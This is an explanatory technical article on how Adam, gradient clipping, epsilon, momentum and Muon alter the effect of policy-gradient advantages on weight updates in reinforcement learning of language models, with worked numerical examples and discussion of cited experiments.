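# How optimizers change what an advantage does to a model's weights: Adam, gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules in reinforcement learning

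## What happens between an advantage and a change in the weights?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it so that actions that scored well become more likely. The program is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to get simulated robots to walk and to play Atari games. They now use it on large language models too, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training on such problems is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

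A policy-gradient algorithm uses the sampled actions and their scores to compute a direction in which to move the weights. An optimizer then converts that direction into the actual change in the weights. The optimizer alters the effect of a score considerably, so the score may end up with no simple relation to the change in a given weight.

### From reward to advantage

The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) defines the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the situation as the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The algorithms work with the logarithm of this probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token.

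The reward is the score, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward alone is a noisy guide. If a model already solves a problem nine times out of ten, one more correct solution adds little information. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's average reward in that situation, and the difference is the advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V$ is the expected total reward from $s$ when the policy acts as it usually does. The true $Q$ and $V$ are unknown in practice, so every algorithm works with an estimate.

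The policy gradient for a set of samples is then

$$g = \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled action changes as that weight increases. The sample's term points in the direction that makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

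Subtracting a baseline from the rewards does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one whatever the weights are, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, averaged over actions drawn from the policy, is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives an average of zero. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states the condition that the baseline must be independent of the reward it is subtracted from. The baseline does change what individual samples contribute, since a wrong answer that earns 0 has no effect without a baseline, but with a baseline of 0.5 the update lowers that answer's probability.

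### PPO and GRPO in outline

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO trains a second network to predict $V$ and uses the prediction as the baseline. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then goes over that batch several times in small portions (minibatches), changing the weights after each portion.

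After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the data. PPO therefore multiplies the advantage by a ratio $\rho$, the new probability of the sampled action divided by the old one. It also clips this ratio, so that a sample's gradient is zero if the advantage is positive and $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and $\rho$ is below $1-\epsilon$. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this setting averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any substitute for it, the average was −0.39. Ratio clipping applies to each sample separately and is unrelated to the clipping of the gradient's length discussed below.

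Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the ratio clipping and drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

In the version that scores only finished answers, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, a single correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, while seven correct answers get about 0.38 each. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in both cases, but its advantage is seven times larger when it is the only one. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

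### The simplest case: one step of SGD

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the optimizer that does least. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the learning rate $\eta$, and adds the result to the weights. (Code usually minimizes a loss, which flips the sign twice and changes nothing.) One step is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

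and the part of it that comes from sample $i$ is $\eta A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. That part is exactly proportional to the advantage. Double $A_i$ and the sample's contribution to every single weight doubles; change its sign and every contribution changes sign. Neither the other samples nor anything that happened earlier in training enters into it, once the advantage and the current weights are fixed. This is the reference case, and it is not only a textbook one: Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained language models of up to 8 billion weights with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1.

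Much writing seems to assume that weights change roughly in proportion to the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* says that the coefficient in front of the log-probability gradient "determines the magnitude of the penalty or reinforcement", and *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes the size of the advantage as "allowing proportional reinforcement". These are reasonable descriptions of the gradient. Problems arise when discussions of trained agents treat reward, reinforcement and weight change as if they rose and fell together, because a claim about what training strengthened, or about what an agent might come to seek, can then rest on evidence about the wrong quantity.

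### Equal advantages, unequal updates

Even under SGD, the update is proportional to the advantage only within a single sample. Two samples with the same advantage can produce very different updates because their log-probability gradients can differ in size.

In a language model, the same advantage produces a much larger gradient on the score of an unlikely token than on that of a likely one. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.95 for a token with a 5% probability and 0.05 for one with a 95% probability, so with equal advantages the gradient on the unlikely token's score is nineteen times as large.

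In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of a single token's gradient at any layer's activations lies between two bounds proportional to $1-\pi$, provided that no layer shrinks or stretches signals without limit. They then computed GRPO advantages on logic puzzles for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and applied SGD updates with a learning rate of 0.001. Averaged over ten batches, the gradient over all the weights also roughly followed $1-\pi$.

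When the researchers updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 moved more than when they trained on those high-probability tokens alone. When they trained on every token, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely. This is consistent with the SGD formula. Each token's contribution was still proportional to its advantage, but the update is the sum of all the contributions, and for many of these tokens the other contributions outweighed their own.

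The pattern depends on how often the algorithm reuses its data. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) writes a token's push on its own score as

$$(1-\pi)\cdot\rho\cdot A\cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}},$$

where the last factor is 0 if ratio clipping has switched the token off and 1 otherwise. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch of answers. Another group, which had recommended concentrating on uncertain tokens, made sixteen. With more updates the ratios of unlikely tokens scatter much more widely than those of likely ones, so clipping removes more of the unlikely tokens and the likely ones come to dominate. The derivation leans on some convenient assumptions about how the ratios are distributed, but gradient measurements on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model show the same reversal.

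### What a real training step adds

Few practitioners use plain SGD. Schulman and colleagues noted in the PPO paper that Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, usually performs better. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the PPO loop with Adam, from the minibatch gradient to the changed weight. With two common additions, norm clipping and the weight decay of AdamW, the steps below lead from the advantages to one stored weight $\theta_j$. Here $s_{ij}$ is the entry for weight $j$ in the log-probability gradient of sample $i$, so the reference case is $\eta A_i s_{ij}$.

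1. Averaging, $N$: the algorithm divides the summed gradient by the number of samples in the batch.
2. Norm clipping, $c$: if the whole gradient is longer than a set threshold, the training code multiplies every entry by the factor $c$ that brings it down to the threshold; otherwise $c = 1$.
3. First moment, $m_j$: Adam replaces the gradient with a running average of present and past gradients, in which the present one has weight $1-\beta_1$.
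4. Second moment, $v_j$: Adam divides by the square root of a running average of the weight's squared gradients, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$.
5. Learning rate, $\eta_t$: the optimizer multiplies by whatever rate the schedule sets for step $t$.
6. Weight decay, $\lambda$: AdamW also pulls the weight towards zero by $\eta_t \lambda \theta_j$, whatever the advantages were.
7. Rounding, $R$: the computer stores the nearest number that its format can hold.

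The method of averaging affects how much each token counts. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer first and then over answers, so at equal advantage a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Yang and colleagues, like much later work, weight all tokens equally. A sample's influence also depends on the other samples in the batch. In the GRPO runs examined in *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tokens with positive advantages were a minority both in number and in their share of the policy-gradient loss, partly because the model wrote longer answers to harder questions.

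Put together, the steps give the new weight as

$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = R\!\left[\theta_j + \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\varepsilon} - \lambda\theta_j\right)\right],$$

where the hats mark Adam's correction for the fact that both running averages start from zero. The part that sample $i$ contributes at this step, before rounding, is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \eta_t \cdot \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}} \cdot \frac{c}{N} \cdot \frac{A_i\, s_{ij}}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\varepsilon}.$$

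This holds for the first update on a fresh batch of experience, when every ratio $\rho$ is still 1. From the second minibatch on, $A_i$ is multiplied by the ratio and by a factor of 0 or 1 from ratio clipping. It also leaves out the extra terms that many implementations add to the objective, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

$\Delta_{ij}$ is not exactly proportional to $A_i$, because $c$ and $\hat v_j$ also depend on $A_i$. A larger advantage changes the length of the gradient that the code clips, and it changes the average of squares that Adam uses in its divisor. Both $c$ and $\hat v_j$ also depend on the other samples in the batch, and $\hat v_j$ depends on much earlier batches too.

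Suppose a sample has advantage 2 and slope $s_{ij} = 10^{-4}$ in a batch of 200. It then adds $10^{-6}$ to the averaged gradient. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, this changes the weight by $10^{-7}$. Mukherjee and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$. With those settings, well into a run and without norm clipping, the sample's contribution is again about $10^{-7}$ if the root of the second moment is $10^{-6}$. For another weight with the same slope and a root of $10^{-7}$, the contribution is about nine times larger. Weight decay, at their setting of 0.01, also shrinks every weight by one part in a hundred million at each step.

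The updated weight is then rounded to a value the number format can store. Mukherjee and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, more than a thousand times the contribution just computed. They give the rounding of small updates as one reason most weights are unchanged after such training. Their memory accounting includes a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate until the bfloat16 copy changes. The bfloat16 weight shifts by the whole gap when a contribution carries the 32-bit total past the halfway point between two storable values, even though an identical contribution one step earlier may have left it unchanged.

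## How does Adam change how far an advantage moves each weight?

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that weight's past gradients. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients, and much of the information in the size of an advantage is lost in the update. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, whose name comes from "adaptive moment estimation".

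### The update rule

Let $g_t$ be one weight's entry in the gradient at step $t$, after the averaging over the batch and any norm clipping. Adam's two running averages for that weight, $m$ and $v$, both start at zero. Each step moves them a fraction of the way towards the newest value:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Adam then applies the bias correction, which divides $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ to give $\hat m_t$, and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ to give $\hat v_t$. The new weight is

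$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Kingma and Ba minimize a loss, so their last line has a minus sign. They suggest $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. These are also the defaults in VeRL, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models.

Without the bias correction, $v$ would be too small early in training. $v_t$ is a weighted sum of the squared gradients up to step $t$, with weights that add up to $1-\beta_2^t$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this total is 0.001 after one step and about 0.01 after ten. If the typical size of the gradient stays constant, $v_t$ is on average that fraction of the true mean square, so dividing by $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects the scale. The same reasoning applies to $m$. Without either correction, the first step would be about 3.2 times too long at the default settings, because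 $m_1$ would be a tenth of the gradient and $\sqrt{v_1}$ about a thirtieth.

### The first step is nearly a sign

At step 1 the corrected averages are simply $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. The change in the weight is then

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|+\varepsilon},$$

which is very close to $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ whenever the gradient is much larger than $\varepsilon$. The weight moves by one learning rate, and the gradient determines only the direction.

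Take a batch with a single sample and look at two weights. Per unit of advantage, the first has a gradient of $10^{-3}$ and the second a gradient of $10^{-7}$. SGD moves them in the ratio 10,000 to 1 at any advantage. Adam's first step, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, moves them by these distances, measured in learning rates:

| Advantage | Weight with gradient $10^{-3}$ per unit | Weight with gradient $10^{-7}$ per unit |
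|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Under SGD every entry would be a tenth of the one above it. Under Adam the first weight moves the same distance in every row, even though the advantage falls by a factor of a thousand. The second weight moves less as the advantage shrinks, but only once its gradient has dropped to about the size of $\varepsilon$. A negative advantage of the same size moves each weight the same distance in the opposite direction.

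How far the second weight moves also depends on how Adam is coded. Kingma and Ba give a slightly faster ordering of the arithmetic, which adds $\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt{v}$ before the bias correction instead of after it. If $\varepsilon$ stays at $10^{-8}$, this has the same effect on the first step as making $\varepsilon$ about 32 times larger in the original ordering. At an advantage of 1, the second weight then moves 0.24 learning rates instead of 0.91.

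After the first step a weight moves a full learning rate only if its recent gradients agree with one another. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel in $m$ but still add up in $v$, so the ratio shrinks. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) describes the method in these terms: the sign of the gradient gives the direction of the step, and the gradient's variance relative to its size determines the length. When the two memory settings are equal, this can be written exactly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, leave out $\varepsilon$ and the bias correction and obtain

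$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \frac{\text{sign}(m_t)}{\sqrt{1+r_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{v_t - m_t^2}{m_t^2}.$$

Here $r_t$ measures how widely the recent gradients scatter compared with their average. If every gradient were ten times larger, $r_t$ would be the same.

In reinforcement learning, the scatter in a weight's gradients seems to be large. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on household tasks in a text-based simulation, using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The root-mean-square change in the hidden-layer weights at each update, averaged over training, was $1.99\times10^{-7}$, about a fifth of the learning rate. If a weight's gradients were independent noise around zero, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ would give steps of about $\sqrt{0.1/1.9} \approx 0.23$ times the learning rate. The measured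 steps are about as long as pure noise would produce, though $\varepsilon$ may also have shortened some of them.

### Multiplying every advantage by a constant

Suppose an engineer makes every advantage in a run ten times larger by giving 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1. With SGD, this has the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried several SGD learning rates on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, training went about equally well at 0.1 and 1 but crashed at 10. Multiplying the policy gradient by 100 at a learning rate of 0.1 would have the same effect as training at 10.

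With Adam almost nothing happens. If every gradient is $k$ times larger, then $\hat m$ is $k$ times larger and $\hat v$ is $k^2$ times larger, so

$$\frac{k\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{k^2\,\hat v_t}} = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}.$$

Kingma and Ba list this among the method's advantages. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states a stronger version, in which each weight's gradient can be multiplied by its own positive constant. If the constants don't change during training and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the weights at every step are exactly the same as they would be without the scaling.

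GRPO cancels a constant factor in the rewards before Adam does, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. PPO as described above has no such division, so Adam cancels the factor instead. In both cases, if we know only that one run gave 10 points per success and another gave 1, we can't infer that the first run changed its weights more.

The cancellation works only if the whole gradient scales by the same factor at every step, which real training code can prevent. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues add a term directly to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001, that penalizes drifting from the starting model. Multiplying the advantages by ten doesn't change this penalty, so its strength relative to the rewards falls to a tenth. Norm clipping with a fixed threshold would also break the condition, because it would shrink the gradient more at some steps than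 at others. And if the scale of the rewards changes halfway through a run, Adam's averages still reflect the old scale for a while.

### Multiplying one sample's advantage

A single advantage is different, because the other samples in the batch do not scale with it. On the first step, with $\varepsilon$ negligible, the weight moves by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \eta\;\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i A_i\, s_{ij}\Big).$$

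Suppose the other samples together contribute $+3\times10^{-6}$ to a weight's gradient, and one sample with an advantage of 1 contributes $-1\times10^{-6}$. The total is $+2\times10^{-6}$, and Adam raises the weight by one learning rate. Doubling the sample's advantage to 2 reduces the total to $+1\times10^{-6}$, but Adam still raises the weight by one learning rate. Doubling it again to 4 makes the total $-1\times10^{-6}$, and Adam lowers the weight by one learning rate. SGD's steps in the three cases would have been in the proportion 2, 1 and −1.

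If the sample had pushed in the same direction as the others, its advantage would not have changed the step, only how much of it came from each sample. If the sample contributes 1 and the others contribute 3 in total, the sample accounts for a quarter of the movement. With ten times the advantage, it accounts for 10 parts in 13, about 77%, and the share of all the other samples drops from 75% to 23%.

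The size of an advantage still matters. On some weights, a sample pushes in the opposite direction to the rest of the batch. As its advantage grows, the sample outweighs the rest of the batch on more of these weights, so the policy as a whole shifts further towards or away from the sampled action. But with Adam, this shift does not grow in proportion to the advantage, and it stops growing once the sample determines the direction of the update on every weight where its gradient isn't zero.

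Later in training, most of $\hat v$ comes from earlier batches, so for ordinary advantages a sample's push on a weight is again roughly proportional to its advantage, with a different constant for each weight. In the unusual case where a weight receives a gradient after a long run of zeros, Kingma and Ba's formula gives a step of $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, or about 3.2 times at the default settings. The size of the advantage doesn't affect this step, provided the gradient is large enough for $\varepsilon$ not to matter.

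### When epsilon brings the size back

The constant $\varepsilon$ is there so that a weight with no gradients does not produce a division of zero by zero. It also limits scale invariance. Compared with $\varepsilon = 0$, the update shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat v}}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}.$$

The ratio $\sqrt{\hat v}/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$ is 0.99 if the root second moment $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is a hundred times $\varepsilon$, one half if the two are equal, and 0.01 if the root is a hundredth of $\varepsilon$. When the root is far below $\varepsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant and the update is approximately $\eta \hat m/\varepsilon$, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. Doubling every advantage in the run then roughly doubles the movement of these weights, but barely changes the movement of any weights in the same network whose root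 is far above $\varepsilon$.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how small the gradients are. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the AI company MiniMax's paper on a language model with 456 billion weights, reports that gradients during reinforcement learning ranged from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$. Most were smaller than $10^{-14}$, which is a millionth of the default $\varepsilon$. With that default, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$ would move by a millionth of a learning rate per step. MiniMax lowered $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$, so the same weight would move by 0.91 of a learning rate. Even then, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-18}$ would move by only a thousandth of a learning rate.

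MiniMax says it made the change because VeRL's default settings could prevent training from converging. This is limited evidence about $\varepsilon$, because the company also lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 and attributes the problem to unsuitable values of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ in general.

The figures also describe gradients, but whether $\varepsilon$ dominates depends on the root of Adam's second moment, which is a running average of squared gradients. One large gradient can dominate that average for many steps. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually $10^{-14}$ but reaches $10^{-7}$ once every hundred steps. Its mean square is about $10^{-16}$, so the root is about $10^{-8}$, the same as the default $\varepsilon$, although 99% of its gradients are far smaller. MiniMax doesn't report the proportion of weights for which $\varepsilon$ dominates, and it could be well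 below the proportion of tiny gradients.

Work on other kinds of training shows the effect of $\varepsilon$ more directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns which parts of a language model are responsible for a given output. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam did worse than SGD when the parts were as small as single neurons. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-2}$, and tuning the learning rate along with it, closed this gap. According to the paper, dividing by the second moment had removed useful information about the relative sizes of the gradients, which a large $\varepsilon$ preserves.

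However, the arithmetic for a single step does not necessarily predict a whole run. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, trained a transformer and followed one rarely used row of its weights. To predict the effect of making $\varepsilon$ ten thousand times larger, Kyo reran Adam's formula on fixed gradients with the new value. In actual runs with the larger $\varepsilon$, the row kept 8.9 to 11.4 times more of its movement than the calculation predicted. A likely reason is that gradients depend on the weights, so a row that has moved less then receives different gradients, which a replay cannot reproduce. The transformer was small and was not trained with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning has the same feedback, and the policy also generates its own data. The calculations above for MiniMax's weights are therefore best read as describing a single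 step.

### How much Adam's step sizes differ between weights in RLVR

If all weights had the same second moment, Adam's division would amount to using one learning rate for the whole network, and SGD with momentum could do the same. Mukherjee and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that the division may matter far less in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model both ways with identical AdamW settings and examined the divisor, $\sqrt{v}$, at step 50 for 430 million of its weights. Its standard deviation across those weights was $5.11\times10^{-6}$ in supervised fine-tuning and $2.29\times10^{-7}$ in RLVR, about 22 times smaller.

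The measurement does not support that conclusion. If the RLVR gradients were just the supervised gradients divided by 22, the standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ would be 22 times smaller, but Adam would make the same updates in both runs, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. A standard deviation in absolute units depends on both the overall size of the gradients and the differences between weights, and Adam cancels only the overall size.

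For the same averaged gradient, and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the ratio between two weights' second moments determines how much further Adam moves one than the other. If the square roots of the second moments are $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, their standard deviation is $4.5\times10^{-7}$, and Adam moves the first weight ten times as far as the second. If the roots are $1.0\times10^{-5}$ and $1.1\times10^{-5}$, their standard deviation is slightly larger, $5\times10^{-7}$, but Adam moves the first weight only 10% further.

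The same paper contains a better measurement, made to choose a learning rate for SGD. The researchers computed each weight's effective learning rate, $\eta/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$, again at step 50 of a GRPO run, this time on programming problems. With a nominal rate of $10^{-6}$, the effective rates ran from about 0.1 to 100, and most were between 1 and 10. By this measure, Adam's division considerably changed how far weights moved relative to one another in RLVR. Even among typical weights, the same averaged gradient could move one weight up to ten times as far as another, and at the extremes about a thousand times as far.

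The range also indicates how much $\varepsilon$ mattered in that run. Effective rates between 1 and 10 correspond to values of $\sqrt{v}$ between about $10^{-6}$ and $9\times10^{-8}$, so for typical weights $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ made up between 1% and 10% of the denominator, and their updates were close to scale-invariant. The top of the range, 100, equals $\eta/\varepsilon$, the highest rate the formula allows, and a weight reaches it only when $\sqrt{v}$ is negligible compared with $\varepsilon$. The formula omits bias correction, which at step 50 would multiply $\sqrt{v}$ by about 4.5, so the rates AdamW actually used were somewhat lower for most weights, and $\varepsilon$ had even less influence.

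Typical values here differ from MiniMax's by at least seven orders of magnitude, although both runs used reinforcement learning on language models. The comparison is inexact because one set of values is gradients and the other is root second moments. The size of the model, the number of tokens in a batch and the fact that each token uses only a tenth of MiniMax-M1's weights may all contribute to the difference. Neither run is enough to establish whether $\varepsilon$ generally matters in RLVR.

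Showing that Adam's division matters less in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning would require the relative spread for both, such as the standard deviation of $\log\sqrt{v}$, but Mukherjee and colleagues give effective rates only for RLVR. Raw sizes may mislead here. Zhou and colleagues found that the raw moments varied in scale, while a rescaled version of $r_t$, the quantity that sets the length of Adam's steps, had a similar distribution in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, their quantity describes the noise in each weight's gradient over time, not the differences between weights. RLVR may still be able to do without Adam, but the evidence for that is Mukherjee and colleagues' direct test of training with SGD, not the smaller standard deviation.

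### Muon scales whole matrices

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, and Adam treats every entry in them separately. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on each matrix as a unit. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as Adam does, and arranges it as a matrix $M$ of the same shape as the weights. Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition

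$$M = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

which expresses it as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strengths are the entries of $\Sigma$. Muon discards them and moves the weights along $UV^\top$, in which every pattern has a strength of 1. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication known as Newton–Schulz iterations. Ruan and colleagues used five rounds, and left the weights outside the hidden matrices, such as the token embeddings, to AdamW.

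If $M$ contained two patterns with strengths of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$, SGD with momentum would move the weights 10,000 times further along the first, while an exact version of Muon would move them equally far along both. Multiplying every advantage by a constant scales all the singular values without changing $U$ or $V$, so Muon's update, like Adam's, doesn't depend on the overall scale of the rewards. A single sample's advantage still affects the update because it changes the patterns themselves.

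Ruan and colleagues measured how evenly updates spread over the available patterns, on a scale where values near 0 mean that a few patterns dominate and 1 means that all have equal strength. In GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-weight model, AdamW's updates scored 0.015 and Muon's scored between 0.585 and 0.635. AdamW evens out how far individual weights move, but its updates were still concentrated in a few patterns. With Muon, a pattern that the advantages push only weakly can move the weights nearly as far as one they push strongly, even when the weak pattern is mostly noise.

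## How do earlier gradients alter what a later advantage does?

Earlier batches affect a later update through both of Adam's running averages. The average of gradients, $m$, still includes gradients from earlier batches, and the average of squared gradients, $v$, sets the divisor that scales the update. Two samples with the same advantage and log-probability gradient can therefore move a weight by different amounts if one follows a run of small gradients and the other follows a run of large ones.

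### Momentum spreads each push over many steps

Written out in full, and without the bias correction, the first moment is

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\left(g_t + \beta_1 g_{t-1} + \beta_1^2 g_{t-2} + \dots\right).$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient's coefficient in the average is 0.1 at its own step, 0.09 at the next and 0.081 at the one after. The coefficients add up to one over time. If the divisor and the learning rate stay constant, the model weight receives 10% of the gradient's total push at once, 65% within ten steps and 90% within 22, with an average delay of nine steps.

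The current batch therefore contributes only a small part of the update at its step. If the gradients at successive steps are identical, the newest one contributes a tenth of the update. If they are independent noise of constant size, it accounts for $1-\beta_1^2$, or 19%, of the variance of $m$.

The clearest case is a batch in which every advantage is zero, as happens in GRPO when all the answers to each question get the same reward. SGD would leave the weights unchanged. Adam multiplies $m$ by 0.9 and $v$ by 0.999, so its next step is $0.9/\sqrt{0.999} \approx 0.90$ times as long as the previous one and goes in the same direction. If all later batches were the same, these shrinking steps would add up to about nine times the length of the last step before the zero-advantage batches began. All of this movement comes from the advantages of answers in earlier batches.

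This assumes that the training code runs the optimizer with a gradient of zero. Code that skips the step leaves the weights unchanged, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would add a gradient. A whole batch of zero advantages is also unlikely in large runs. For example, NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used 256 prompts per batch and filtered out those that the model always or never solved.

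A single weight can go without a gradient much more often. In a model that keeps its input embeddings separate from its output layer, a rare word's embedding gets no gradient from a batch that doesn't contain the word. With momentum, the embedding keeps moving noticeably for about twenty steps after the word last appeared. A long run of zero gradients also makes the next nonzero gradient move the embedding slightly more, because $v$ decays during the run. After 100 steps, $v$ has fallen by 10%, which lowers the divisor by 5%.

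### Do leftover pushes agree with new gradients?

Whether the push left over from earlier gradients helps depends partly on whether successive gradients point the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this with the cosine between the stored momentum and the new gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. They ran both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on programming tasks, in essentially the same set-up they used for the divisor $\sqrt{v}$.

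At step 50 they saved the gradient just before the optimizer ran and the first moment just after. The saved first moment already contained a tenth of the new gradient, which would have raised the cosine, so they removed it:

$$m_{t-1} = \frac{m_t - (1-\beta_1)\,g_t}{\beta_1}.$$

The cosine between $m_{t-1}$ and $g_t$ was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RLVR.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low value to the changing policy. Each update alters the model's answers, so gradients from a few steps ago may no longer point in a useful direction. But sampling noise would give the same result. If every gradient is the sum of a fixed part and independent noise thirty times as long, the expected cosine is about 0.005. The short AdamW steps that Ruan and colleagues measured also fit the noise explanation.

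Whether momentum helps depends on which explanation is right. If old gradients are only noisy, averaging them would shrink the noise in this example from thirty times the steady part to about seven times. If they are out of date, averaging adds updates that no longer suit the policy. One could tell the two explanations apart by computing two gradients from different batches at the same weights. A cosine near zero between them would point to noise, because the policy would not have changed.

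The cosine of 0.997 for supervised fine-tuning is also surprisingly high. If a gradient is a steady part plus independent noise, this value requires noise less than 8% as long as the steady part, which is very little for batches of 256 different programs. Weights with large gradients dominate a cosine, so a few of them with consistent gradients could produce this value even if most weights behaved differently. Both figures come from one step of one run, so they don't show how much the cosine varies during training.

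Training without momentum gives more direct evidence about whether momentum matters. Removing the first moment from AdamW gives RMSProp, which divides each new gradient by the root of the second moment. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two optimizers in GRPO training on mathematics, using three models, each with two limits on answer length. RMSProp had the higher average score in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. However, they reported the better of two learning rates for RMSProp and used only one for AdamW, which could account for differences of that size.

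They also added momentum to SGD, which lowered the average score in four of six comparisons. The largest drop was from 55.8 to 47.1, on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. All of that drop came from two sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year. On the other four tests, the averages were nearly the same or better with momentum. These results suggest that RLVR can work without momentum, but they are too noisy to show that momentum does harm.

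### When gradients suddenly become larger

The second moment changes much more slowly than the first, and this matters most when the size of the gradients changes. Ellis and colleagues analysed a weight whose gradient has been constant for a long time and then becomes $k$ times larger and stays there. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the length of the $n$th step after the jump, in learning rates, is

$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^n + k(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}.$$

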